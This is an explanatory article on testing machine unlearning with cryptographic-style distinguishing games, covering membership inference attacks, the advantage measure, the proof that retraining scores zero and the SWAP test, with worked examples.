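# Distinguishing-advantage games for testing machine unlearning

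## Machine unlearning and tests based on membership attacks

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. A distinguishing-advantage game tests whether this worked. A challenger unlearns a set of examples. An adversary then examines the resulting model and must decide whether the examples it receives come from that set or from data never used in training. A larger advantage over random guessing means that the unlearned examples still have more influence on the model.

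Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) adapted this kind of game from cryptography in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. An earlier version of the paper (2024) was titled *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. They intended the game to fix an older, cruder test, in which an evaluator attacks the unlearned model and reports how well the attack did. This section describes the older test first because the game is hard to understand without it.

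### Removing data from a trained model

Removing the influence of a patient's record from a trained model is much harder than deleting the record from a database, which takes one command. Training spreads the effect of each example over the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour.

Data protection law is the usual reason for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with some exceptions, and Tu and colleagues point out that an organisation that trained a model on such data may have to update the model as well. Other reasons have little to do with privacy. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, a paper on unlearning in image generators, mention correcting harmful content. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine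 Unlearning*, add the need to correct bias and spurious correlations after a model is in use.

Suppose a hospital trained a diagnostic model on 50,000 scans, and the patients who provided 5,000 of those scans withdraw their consent. Those 5,000 scans are the forget set, and the other 45,000 are the retain set. A tester also needs a test set of scans that were never used in training, and can use 5,000 to match the size of the forget set.

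The hospital could discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This is called retraining, and it is the reference for perfect unlearning because the forget set cannot have influenced a model that was never trained on it. But more patients may withdraw next month, and Mandal and Gottwald call retraining large models after each request computationally infeasible.

Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. Exact unlearning still requires a result indistinguishable from a retrained model. One way to achieve this with less computation is to partition the training data in advance, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part of the system. Approximate unlearning drops the requirement of an exact match and edits the existing model. The simplest edit is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the loss, which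 measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. Gradient ascent takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set. Mandal and Gottwald explain that these steps can ruin the model by destroying what it learned from the retain set. Many later methods mix the ascent with ordinary training steps on the retain set, or constrain it in some other way.

Such a procedure is not guaranteed to produce a model like one retrained without the data. It might remove too little, or damage the model's behaviour on the forget set so badly that the damage itself is a trace of the removed data. Removal is harder to measure than running time or accuracy, and Mazhar and Galhotra stress that there is rarely a perfect check for whether a model has forgotten something. The distance between the edited parameters and those of a retrained model is an unreliable measure, because two correct retrainings also differ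 from each other, depending on the order of the data and the random starting point. Mathematical guarantees such as certified removal exist mainly for simple kinds of model, so the remaining option is to test removal by attacking the model.

### A membership attack with one threshold

A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Examples in the training data are called *members*. The attack can work because training lowers the loss on members specifically, so a model is often more accurate and more confident on them than on unseen data.

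Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, studied one of the simplest possible attacks. The attacker queries the model once on an example, computes the loss, and compares it with the average loss over the training set, which developers often publish. If the example's loss is lower, the attacker answers "member". If the hospital's average training loss were 0.20, the attacker would classify a scan with loss 0.05 as a member and one with loss 0.90 as a non-member.

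They tested the attack on image classifiers, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It identified more than 99% of the members on all three datasets. Its precision, the share of "member" answers that were right, was 0.505 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.694 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.874 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). An earlier attack had somewhat higher precision, at 0.517 on MNIST, 0.72 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on CIFAR-100, but it needed hundreds of shadow models. An attacker trains these models on similar data to learn how to tell members from non-members.

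Catching 99% of members sounds impressive until one asks how many non-members the attack flagged along with them. Two rates keep the account straight:

- The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attack calls members.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it also calls members.

Yeom and colleagues define *membership advantage* as the first minus the second:

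$$\text{advantage} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the reported precision implies a false-positive rate of about 0.98 on MNIST, so the attack labeled nearly every example a member and its advantage was only about 0.02. The same calculation gives an advantage of about 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.85 on CIFAR-100.

The same quantity has a second reading. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the attacker receives a member or a non-member. Half the time the example is a member and the attacker is right with probability TPR; the other half it is not, and the attacker is right with probability 1 − FPR. Averaging the two gives the *balanced accuracy*:

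$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{1 + \text{advantage}}{2}$$

Mandal and Gottwald ran a loss-based attack on their unlearned image generators. They used images from the retained class as members and images from the forgotten class as non-members, and found an advantage of about 6%. By the formula, the attacker is right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

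These results depend on where the attacker sets the threshold. Loosening it identifies more members but also misclassifies more non-members as members. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the attack in one number that does not depend on any particular threshold. For a loss-based attack, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither group tends to have lower losses than the other, and an AUC of 1 means that the losses separate the groups perfectly. The 6% above is the largest gap between the two rates anywhere along the curve.

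The attacker's advantage comes mostly from overfitting, that is, from a model doing better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues analyse an attacker who answers "member" if the model classifies an example correctly and "non-member" otherwise. This attacker's advantage equals the model's training accuracy minus its accuracy on new data, so it is 0.18 for a model that is right on 98% of its training examples and 80% of new ones. However, a model can also leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues designed a training procedure that deliberately hides membership information behind secret queries, and the resulting models generalised normally while revealing almost all of that information to anyone who knew the queries. A small gap between loss on training data and loss on new data is therefore weak evidence that a model retains no information about an example.

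### Grading an unlearning method by its attack score

To test unlearning, the evaluator runs the attack on the unlearned model, treating the forget set as members and the test set as non-members. If the unlearning worked, the attacker should be unable to tell the 5,000 withdrawn scans from 5,000 scans the hospital never used, so a poor attack score counts as good unlearning. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes membership attacks as a de facto standard for privacy auditing, including for unlearning.

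Tu and colleagues find three things wrong with reading the score this way.

Retraining does not always score best when methods are graded by 1 minus the AUC, where higher is meant to be better. One set of tests used models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can matter. At the strongest noise setting tried, retraining scored 0.479, while SalUn, an approximate method that edits only the parameters most relevant to the forget set, scored 0.488. The gap is small and may be partly due to chance. But retraining is the definition of successful unlearning, so if an approximate method can outscore it, retraining's score does not mark the top of the scale. On models trained without differential privacy, retraining did lead, at 0.488, but the model that had not been unlearned at all came second with 0.380, ahead of all six approximate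 methods, which scored between 0.244 and 0.325. Perhaps all six made the forget set easier to pick out, but it would be rash to conclude that from this score alone.

A method can also score better than retraining could by driving the loss on the forget set far above the loss on ordinary unseen data, which pushes 1 minus the AUC towards 1. But an attacker who reversed every answer would then easily identify the forget set.

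The second problem is that the score depends on how the data happened to be split between the forget set and the test set. Tu and colleagues show this with a toy case of six examples, A to F, none of them in the retain set. An attack on the retrained model flags A, E and F as forgotten data, but not B, C and D. It gives the same answers however the six are divided, because the retrained model depends only on the retain set. Two imperfect unlearning methods are then compared. The first slightly raises the attack's confidence that each forget-set example is forgotten data, and the second raises it twice as much, so the second is worse. The number of correct answers out of six is as follows.

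| Forget set | Test set | Retraining | Better method | Worse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D, E, F | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D, E, F | A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For the retrained model, the attack goes from 2 correct answers to 4, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. The attack is biased on certain examples, and how the examples are divided determines whether that bias looks like skill.

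Comparing against a retrained model does not reliably cancel this effect. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) notes that most earlier work compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained one. In the top row of the table, this comparison works, giving excesses of 1 and 2. In the bottom row, both excesses are zero, so two leaky methods appear perfect. Using only six examples exaggerates the effect, and chance variation shrinks with thousands in each set. But the differences between good unlearning methods can also be small, so subtracting a baseline on one division does not ensure that the remaining difference is signal.

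Finally, different attacks can catch different members. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran three well-known attacks against a CIFAR-10 model, each with its false-positive rate held to 0.1, and found minimal overlap among the members they caught. Even three copies of a single attack, built from the same data with different random seeds, caught largely different members. An ensemble of attacks beat the best single attack on CIFAR-10 by 36% in AUC and caught five times as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These were ordinary trained models, not unlearned ones, so the figures do not carry over directly. Still, one attack may detect an example that another misses, so a good result on a single attack covers only what that attack can detect.

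Even the ranking of attacks is unsettled. Chen and colleagues compared attacks under two sets of assumptions. In the first, the attacker may tune the settings using the true membership labels, and in the second, the attacker has to estimate them from other data. Which attacks did well depended heavily on those assumptions and on the measure of success, so the results of two papers that grade unlearning with different attacks may not be comparable.

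### Games with a secret bit

Cryptographers faced a similar difficulty long ago, because one codebreaker's failure to break a cipher is weak evidence that the cipher is secure. They therefore defined security by a game between two players. The *challenger* runs the system being tested and holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. The *adversary*, which can be any algorithm within some limit on computing time, interacts with the system under set rules and then guesses the bit.

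In the standard example, the adversary picks two messages of equal length and sends them to the challenger. The challenger encrypts the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1, and returns the result. The adversary has to say which message was encrypted.

Suppose the cipher replaces each letter with another using a fixed, secret table. The adversary submits AA and AB. If the two encrypted letters are the same, the message was AA; otherwise it was AB. The adversary is always right, so the cipher fails, even though the adversary hasn't learned any entry in the table. Now suppose the challenger shifts each letter by a fresh random amount. Every pair of letters is then equally likely whichever message was encrypted, so no adversary can do better than guessing.

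The adversary's *advantage* puts a number on this:

$$\text{advantage} = \left|\Pr[\text{answer } 1 \mid \text{bit} = 1] - \Pr[\text{answer } 1 \mid \text{bit} = 0]\right|$$

The advantage is 1 for the fixed table and 0 for the random shifts. An adversary that always answers 1 also has an advantage of 0, because it answers 1 equally often in both cases. Apart from the absolute value, this is the same as the membership advantage, with "member" and "non-member" in place of the two messages. Yeom and colleagues also used a secret bit to set up their membership experiment.

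A cipher counts as secure when *every* efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, which is a much stronger requirement than resisting one attack. The scale also has a fixed zero, since any adversary, even a badly designed one, has an advantage of exactly 0 against a perfect cipher. Raw attack scores for unlearning have neither property. Tu and colleagues aim to give unlearning tests both by making the unlearning algorithm the challenger and using the secret bit to decide whether the adversary receives examples from the forget set or the test set.

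## How the unlearning game is set up

Tu and colleagues call their test the *unlearning sample inference game*. To set it up, an evaluator needs an unlearning algorithm, an adversary and a finite dataset. The evaluator also needs weights for the examples in the dataset, which together form the *sensitivity distribution*, and the *unlearning portion* α, which is the fraction of the training data that the algorithm has to remove. A play of the game has an initialization phase, a challenger phase and an adversary phase.

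### One play from start to finish

Suppose the dataset holds 1,100 labelled photographs and α is 0.1. In the initialization phase, the evaluator splits the photographs at random into a retain set R, a forget set F and a test set T, subject to two restrictions:

$$\alpha = \frac{|F|}{|R \cup F|}, \qquad |F| = |T|$$

Here |F| is the number of examples in F, and R ∪ F is the retain and forget sets together, which is all the training data. These restrictions determine all three sizes. If the dataset has N examples, the test set takes |F| of them and leaves N − |F| for training, so |F| = α(N − |F|). Solving for |F| gives

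$$|F| = \frac{\alpha N}{1 + \alpha} = \frac{0.1 \times 1100}{1.1} = 100$$

The forget set and the test set have 100 photographs each, and the retain set has the other 900. Every split with these sizes is equally likely, and the number of such splits has 284 digits.

The evaluator also builds the oracle, which returns one example each time the adversary calls it. A secret bit b, fixed for the whole play, controls whether the examples come from the forget set (b = 0) or the test set (b = 1). The sensitivity distribution determines each example's chance of being drawn from that set. With equal weights, each of the 100 photographs has a 1% chance on every call, and the same photograph can come up twice.

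In the challenger phase, the challenger receives R and F and knows which is which. It trains a model on all 1,000 photographs in R ∪ F and then runs the unlearning algorithm to remove the 100 in F. Writing LR for the learning algorithm and UL for the unlearning algorithm, the resulting model is

$$m = \mathrm{UL}(\mathrm{LR}(R \cup F),\, F)$$

Because both algorithms may involve chance, Tu and colleagues describe the outcome as a probability distribution over models. This distribution depends on the split and the unlearning algorithm but not on the secret bit. The bit affects only the oracle, whereas in the encryption game the challenger used it to choose which message to encrypt.

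In the adversary phase, the adversary interacts with the model and the oracle and then answers 0 or 1. From the adversary's side, a play with b = 1 might go like this:

1. The evaluator splits the data and sets the bit. The adversary receives nothing.
2. The challenger trains on 1,000 photographs and unlearns 100 of them. The adversary still receives nothing, and it never gets the model from before the unlearning.
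3. The adversary gains access to the unlearned model. It can submit photographs of its own and study the model's confidence in each answer.
4. The adversary calls the oracle and receives a photograph of a ship. The photograph comes from the test set, but the adversary doesn't know that. It submits the photograph to the model, which gives "ship" a confidence of 62%.
5. The adversary may call the oracle again, if the version of the game allows it. Every further photograph also comes from the test set.
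6. The adversary answers. The correct answer is 1.

One correct answer could be luck, so the adversary's advantage in this game is an average over all the splits.

### Random splits

If the evaluator always used the same split, an adversary could win without looking at the model, by comparing whatever the oracle returned with a built-in list of the 100 photographs in the forget set. A good score requires that no efficient adversary does well, so this adversary would make every unlearning algorithm fail, including retraining. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) describe this as a general hazard in *SoK*, a survey of privacy games in machine learning. If a game's parameters determine the right answer, some adversary has that answer hard-coded, and a statement about all adversaries becomes uninformative. When all splits are equally likely, a list written in advance matches the forget set no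 better than the test set on average.

Tu and colleagues give two other reasons for uniform splits. One is that evaluators can rarely estimate which data people will ask to remove, so most evaluations of unlearning already draw the forget set uniformly. The other is that their proofs require uniform splits. Uniform splits are less realistic, though, because actual requests may cover a whole class of data at once, and they cite evidence that unlearning is much harder for such requests.

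Random splits also make the result an average, which can obscure an outlier. Salem and colleagues distinguish games by how the challenge is chosen. Random challenges measure the average case, challenges fixed from outside measure the risk to particular records, and challenges picked by the adversary measure the worst case. Suppose the unlearned model completely gives away one of the 100 forgotten photographs and nothing about the other 99. An adversary with a single oracle call receives that photograph 1% of the time, so its advantage is only about 0.01.

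Because the evaluator has to train models on splits it chooses, the game measures how well an unlearning algorithm works on a type of data and does not directly check a particular past deletion. A hospital that has already removed 5,000 withdrawn scans from its model could use the game to learn whether its method tends to work, but the random splits would not reproduce the set of patients who withdrew.

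### Equal sizes and unequal weights

Tu and colleagues make the forget set and the test set equal in size to avoid biases unrelated to the model, such as a difference in how often examples repeat. Suppose the forget set had 100 photographs and the test set had 1,000, and the adversary called the oracle 40 times. It would almost certainly see a repeat if the photographs came from the forget set, but would see one only about 55% of the time if they came from the test set. It could then make a good guess at the bit by counting repeats.

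Equal sizes also mean that every split has a partner in which the forget set and the test set are swapped, and the proof that retraining scores zero relies on this pairing. However, the test set must be held out from training, and it takes up α/(1 + α) of the dataset, which is 9% at α = 0.1 and a third at α = 0.5.

The sensitivity distribution lets the evaluator give more weight to data whose leakage matters more. Suppose 10 of the 100 photographs in the forget set show medical conditions, and the evaluator gives each of them five times the weight of an ordinary photograph. The oracle then returns a medical photograph 50/140 of the time, or 36%, instead of 10%, so a challenger that fails on those photographs is penalized more. Because the evaluator chooses the weights, two evaluators who disagree about what is sensitive can get different scores for the same algorithm. Tu and colleagues used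 equal weights in their experiments because they had no reason to prefer some images over others.

They also argue that requiring equal sizes loses no generality, since an evaluator can imitate unequal sets by giving some examples a weight of zero. This seems too optimistic, because the examples get their weights before the split, and a random split puts zero-weight examples in both sets. One set may end up effectively larger by chance, but the evaluator can't choose to make the forget set the larger one.

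### A challenger that picks its own learning algorithm

The challenger supplies both a learning algorithm and an unlearning algorithm. Tu and colleagues allow this because methods with a mathematical guarantee, such as certified removal, pair the two, with training designed to make later deletions efficient and provably good. Tu and colleagues doubt that anyone could design an efficient unlearning method with a strong guarantee for an arbitrary learning algorithm.

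The score therefore applies to the learning and unlearning algorithms together. An unlearning algorithm may do well after one kind of training and badly after another, which matters to an organisation whose model is already trained. A challenger could also choose a learning algorithm that learns nothing, such as one that always produces a model that answers "ship" to every photograph. No adversary would have any advantage against that model, because it contains no learned information to remove.

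For this reason, an evaluator has to measure accuracy and running time separately, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. Other evaluations combine them. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which 1,121 teams tried to remove some users' face images from a model that predicts age. The organisers multiplied each entry's forgetting score by its accuracy relative to a retrained model, on both the retain set and the test set, so the model that always answers "ship" would do badly. They also limited running time to roughly 20% of retraining time.

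### What the adversary can see and compute

By default the adversary has *black-box* access: it can submit inputs to the model and read the outputs but can't inspect the parameters. The game also works with *white-box* access, where the adversary has the parameters too. Salem and colleagues associate black-box access with models behind an online service and white-box access with models installed on users' own devices. They also describe other settings, such as one where the adversary knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and a stricter black box that returns only the top label, without a confidence score.

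The choice between white-box and black-box access depends on the purpose of the test. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* that attacks for evaluating unlearning usually assume a powerful attacker, often with white-box access, while attacks that model a real threat often assume black-box access. By that standard, the default of Tu and colleagues somewhat favors the challenger. How much this matters in practice is unclear, since Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier work in which white-box access did not always improve an attack.

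The adversary does not have the model from before the unlearning in either setting, so someone who had saved that model's outputs would know more. Fu and colleagues define a game for that case, in which the adversary sees the outputs of both the original and the unlearned model and has to say whether an example is forgotten, retained or unseen.

The adversary must also be efficient. A black-box adversary's running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of examples; for a white-box adversary, the number of parameters is used instead. This limit excludes brute-force attacks. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) describes one in which an attacker who knows the full dataset, both models and a mostly deterministic unlearning procedure could in theory identify the forget set by exhaustive search. With 100 photographs forgotten out of 1,000, the attacker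 would have about 6 × 10¹³⁹ candidates to check, so it is reasonable not to count such an attack against an unlearning method. But the definition restricts only how the running time grows, so it sets no limit on the hours of computing an adversary may use for one dataset of fixed size.

### One oracle call or many

Tu and colleagues define two kinds of adversary. A *weak adversary* can study the model without a time limit and build a classifier, but it calls the oracle exactly once and answers with the classifier's output for that example. A *strong adversary* can call the oracle many times and combine what it learns, including any relations among the examples. An attack that trains hundreds of shadow models is still weak if it judges each example on its own, because "weak" refers only to the single oracle call.

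Making many calls instead of one can greatly increase the adversary's advantage. Suppose a classifier answers "test set" for 55% of the examples from the test set and 45% of those from the forget set. With one call, the adversary is right 55% of the time. With 101 calls and a majority vote, it is right about 84% of the time, because the bit stays the same throughout a play and each call adds evidence about it. The increase is larger for the outlier described earlier. An adversary that makes 300 calls to the forget set has a 95% chance of receiving the one photograph that the model reveals. If it recognises that photograph without false alarms, its advantage rises from about 0.01 with one call to about 0.95.

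Tu and colleagues defend the strong adversary with the example of an attacker who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain images from a web page. The developer's software probably collected either all the images on the page or none of them, so the attacker can pool weak evidence from every image. Tu and colleagues argue that large-scale attackers would care more about accuracy over such a group than about accuracy on any single image.

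This is a good argument for allowing many calls, and the unchanging bit fits it well, since everything the oracle returns has the same status. The random split fits it less well because it assigns images individually and does not keep pages together. If two of the 1,100 photographs come from the same page and one is in the forget set, the probability that the other is too is only 99/1099, or 9%. The adversary therefore receives images that share a status but mostly come from different pages. To reproduce the web-page case, the evaluator would have to move whole pages between the sets, which uniform splitting does not allow.

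Tu and colleagues knew of no available attack that uses relations among examples, so all the adversaries in their experiments were weak.

### A game with one example and one coin

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, had already adapted the membership game to unlearning. Their challenger samples a training set from a data distribution, trains a model, chooses a subset to forget and unlearns it. It then flips a fair coin to decide whether to send the adversary a forgotten example or an example from the distribution that was not in the training set. The adversary also receives the unlearned model, and it knows the data distribution, the learning algorithm and the unlearning algorithm. It wins if it correctly identifies which kind of example it received.

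The game of Hayes and colleagues is close to that of Tu and colleagues with a weak adversary. Tu and colleagues object mainly that Hayes and colleagues still report the attack's accuracy, so the game adds little beyond a clear experimental procedure. This is a bit harsh, because accuracy converts directly into advantage when the coin is fair. The source of the unseen examples matters more than the unit of measurement.

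Yeom and colleagues noticed the difficulty, and Salem and colleagues later explained it for ordinary membership games. Suppose one image makes up half of the data distribution. The training set almost certainly contains it, in which case an example from outside the training set can't be that image. In the unlearning version, the image would also make up about half of a randomly chosen forget set. An adversary that answers "forgotten" whenever it sees the image, and "unseen" otherwise, has an advantage of about 0.5 without using the model, so it would do equally well against retraining.

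Tu and colleagues avoid this by splitting a finite dataset. If 550 of the 1,100 photographs were copies of the same image, about 50 copies would land in the forget set and about 50 in the test set, and over all splits the two averages would be exactly equal. The flaw in the older game probably makes little difference for ordinary photographs, which seldom repeat exactly. Hayes and colleagues also averaged their results over thousands of models with randomly drawn forget sets, which should cancel much of the bias from any one split. But the rules of their game don't require this averaging, as Tu and colleagues' rules do, so it depends on how the evaluator runs the experiment.

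### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

Another family of tests hides the model's history instead of the source of the examples. The adversary receives a model and has to say whether it comes from retraining without the forget set or from training on everything and then unlearning the forget set. The adversary may know exactly which examples are in the forget set. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* describes the model as inside a black box and justifies the test on the grounds that an attacker who can't distinguish the unlearned model from one that never processed the forget set can't infer anything about the forget set.

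Triantafillou and colleagues used this kind of test to score forgetting in their competition. They trained many models on the full data, unlearned the forget set from each, and retrained many others without it, using different random seeds. For each example in the forget set, they compared the unlearned and retrained models' confidence in the correct label and looked for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the two groups. If the retrained models' confidence for a photograph ranged from 0.55 to 0.65 and the unlearned models' from 0.30 to 0.40, a single cut-off would separate them perfectly, and the method would have failed on that photograph.

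A test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one can fail a method for reasons unrelated to the forgotten data. If an unlearning method retrains the model properly and then rounds every confidence to two decimal places, an adversary who has to tell the models apart will notice the rounding and win nearly every time. In the game of Tu and colleagues, the rounding doesn't help the adversary, because it affects forgotten and unseen photographs in the same way. Their game is therefore better suited to testing whether the removed examples still stand out. Comparing models is stricter and suits someone who wants the unlearned model to match a retrained one in every respect.

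Comparing models also requires retrained models, usually many, to show how much retraining varies by chance. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gives the auditor the initial model and the order in which training used the data, so the auditor has fewer sources of randomness to allow for when testing whether an algorithm meets its certified guarantee. The game of Tu and colleagues needs no retrained models for reference, because retraining's advantage is provably zero, but the evaluator must still train a new model and run unlearning on it for every split it tries.

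## How advantage is defined and why retraining scores zero

Each play of the unlearning game ends with the adversary answering 0 or 1. Tu and colleagues measure how often the adversary answers 1 when the oracle holds the forget set, and how often the adversary answers 1 when the oracle holds the test set. They average each rate over all possible splits, and define the advantage as the gap between the two averages.

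### The formula

For an adversary 𝒜 and an unlearning algorithm UL, the definition is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{UL}) = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_\alpha} p_0(s) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_\alpha} p_1(s)\right|$$

It reads aloud as follows:

- Adv(𝒜, UL) is "the advantage of the adversary 𝒜 against the unlearning algorithm UL".
- 𝒮_α is the set of all splits s = (R, F, T) that have the sizes α requires, and K is the number of them. The Σ adds up one term for each split.
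- p₀(s) is the probability that the adversary answers 1, which stands for "test set", when the challenger trains and unlearns on the split s and the oracle draws from the forget set. The oracle in this case is 𝒪_s(0).
- p₁(s) is the same probability when the oracle draws from the test set. The oracle in this case is 𝒪_s(1).

Both probabilities are taken over all the randomness within one split: the random initialization of training, any randomness in the unlearning, the examples the oracle returns, and any random choices the adversary makes.

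Suppose that, averaged over all splits, an adversary answers "1" in 40% of plays when the oracle holds the forget set and in 55% when it holds the test set. Its advantage is 0.15, and would be the same if the two percentages were swapped, because an adversary that is reliably wrong still distinguishes the two sets. An unlearning method therefore can't get a good score by raising the loss on the forget set, as it could when evaluators graded by 1 minus the AUC.

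Advantage belongs to one adversary. To grade the unlearning algorithm itself, Tu and colleagues take the worst case and call the result Unlearning Quality:

$$Q(\mathrm{UL}) = 1 - \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}, \mathrm{UL})$$

The symbol sup, for supremum, denotes the smallest number that no efficient adversary's advantage exceeds. Q lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Running one attack gives only an upper bound on Q. An attack with an advantage of 0.15 shows that Q is at most 0.85, and a better attack could lower that bound.

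Taking the worst case also removes, in principle, the need to choose an attack. Chen and colleagues found that this choice can change which of two unlearning methods, SalUn or SFR-on, appears closer to a retrained model. Q is defined by the strongest attack on each method, which may differ between methods. In practice, nobody can search through all efficient adversaries. In the first version of their paper, Tu and colleagues assumed that a modern attack comes close to the supremum because it is itself the product of an optimization. This is a strong assumption, but a weak attack can only make the unlearning look better than it is.

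### Where the absolute value goes

The formula takes the absolute value only after subtracting one sum from the other, so a positive gap on one split can cancel a negative gap on another.

In the toy case of six examples, the attack flags A, E and F after retraining, however the evaluator divides the six. If A, B and C are the forget set, the attack flags one of the three forgotten examples and two of the three test examples, a gap of −1/3. Swapping the two sets makes the gap +1/3. The gaps cancel over all 20 possible divisions because each flagged example is in the forget set in half of them and in the test set in the other half, so it adds equally to both sums.

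If the formula took the absolute value of the gap on each split before averaging, positive and negative gaps would not cancel. The absolute gap is 1/3 in 18 of the 20 splits and 1 in the other two, so retraining would get an advantage of 0.4 even when the attack has no information about membership.

This cancellation can also hide a leak. An unlearning method might overshoot on half of the splits, leaving the forget set with unusually high loss, and undershoot on the other half, leaving it with unusually low loss. The forget set's loss is then unusual in every play, but an adversary that answers "test set" whenever the loss is low will be right on half of the splits and wrong on the rest, so its advantage may be near zero. A cleverer adversary could check the model for signs of overshooting and reverse its answer when it finds them. The supremum in Q includes that adversary, but an evaluator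 who runs only the simple one will miss the leak.

### The proof for retraining

Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining, so Q(RETRAIN) = 1. They call this property *zero grounding*. The proof pairs each split with its mirror image.

1. Take any split s = (R, F, T) and exchange its last two sets to get s′ = (R, T, F). The forget set and the test set are equal in size, so s′ obeys the same size rules and is also in 𝒮_α. Exchanging the sets again gives back s, and no split is its own mirror image, so all the splits fall into pairs.
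2. Retraining uses R alone, and both splits in a pair have the same R, so the retrained model has the same distribution in both.
3. The oracles exchange roles. The oracle 𝒪_s(0) draws from F. In s′ the set F is the test set, so 𝒪_s′(1) draws from F as well. In the same way, 𝒪_s(1) and 𝒪_s′(0) both draw from T.
4. Write p(F) for the probability that the adversary answers 1 when it has a model retrained on R and an oracle that draws from F, and p(T) for the same probability with an oracle that draws from T. The split s contributes p(F) − p(T) to the difference in the formula. The split s′ contributes p(T) − p(F). Together they contribute

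$$\big[p(F) - p(T)\big] + \big[p(T) - p(F)\big] = 0$$

5. Every split belongs to exactly one pair, so the whole difference is zero, and so is the advantage.

In the earlier example with 1,100 photographs, the retrained model is trained only on the 900 in the retain set. The evaluator labels one of the remaining groups of 100 "forget" and the other "test", but these labels have no effect on the model. Even if an adversary responds differently to ships or blurry pictures, it will do so equally often under either label.

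The proof holds for any adversary, including one with unlimited computing time, unlimited oracle calls and access to the model's parameters. It also holds when the forget set and the test set differ on a particular split, because the mirror image reverses the difference. For this proof, splits don't have to be drawn uniformly. The terms cancel as long as each split is as likely as its mirror image.

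An evaluator could accidentally break the second step, which requires that the retrained model not depend on F or T in any way. Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. If they used the test set for this, the retrained model would depend on T in one split and on F in its mirror image. The two distributions would then differ, and an adversary might have a small advantage even against retraining.

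### The SWAP test

The exact advantage requires an average over far more splits than anyone could try. The SWAP test of Tu and colleagues keeps a single pair:

1. Pick a random split s = (R, F, T).
2. Train a model on R ∪ F, unlearn F, and let the adversary attack the result. Record the signed gap

$$\mathrm{Adv}_s = \Pr(\text{answer } 1 \mid \text{oracle draws from } F) - \Pr(\text{answer } 1 \mid \text{oracle draws from } T)$$

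3. Exchange the two sets. Train a second model on R ∪ T, unlearn T, and let the same adversary attack that one. The set F is now the test set. Record the signed gap Adv_s′ in the same way, with the roles of F and T reversed.
4. Average the two gaps and take the absolute value:

$$\overline{\mathrm{Adv}}_{\{s, s'\}} = \frac{\left|\mathrm{Adv}_s + \mathrm{Adv}_{s'}\right|}{2}$$

When an adversary calls the oracle only once and all examples have equal weight, the evaluator can easily estimate the probabilities by running the attack on every example in the set and counting the answers.

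Retraining still scores zero when the test uses a single pair, because the first four steps of the proof concern only one pair. For any other method the result is an estimate, and another pair would give a somewhat different number. The estimate also tends to be too high. If one pair has an average gap of +0.02 and another has −0.02, the SWAP test gives 0.02 for each, although their average is zero. This matters little for a method that leaks badly, but it could make a very good method look slightly worse than it is.

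The evaluator has to train twice and unlearn twice. They can't reuse the first model for the second half because it was trained on F, which must be unseen data in that half.

### The six examples worked through

In the toy case, the attack gives each example a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the example belongs to the forget set. It flags an example as forgotten if the score is at least 0.5. (The game uses the answer 1 for "test set", while Tu and colleagues use 1 for "forget set" in this example. Reversing every answer changes only the sign of the gap, so the advantage is the same.)

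The two flawed unlearning methods leave the scores of unseen examples unchanged. The better one raises the score of each forgotten example by 0.1, and the worse one by 0.2.

| Example | Score if unseen, or after retraining | Score if forgotten, better method | Score if forgotten, worse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
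| E | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The first case uses A, B and C as the forget set. Among the unseen examples, the attack flags E and F under all three methods, a share of 2/3. Among the forgotten examples, it flags only A after retraining. The better method raises B to the cutoff, so the attack flags A and B. The worse method also raises C to the cutoff, so the attack flags all three.

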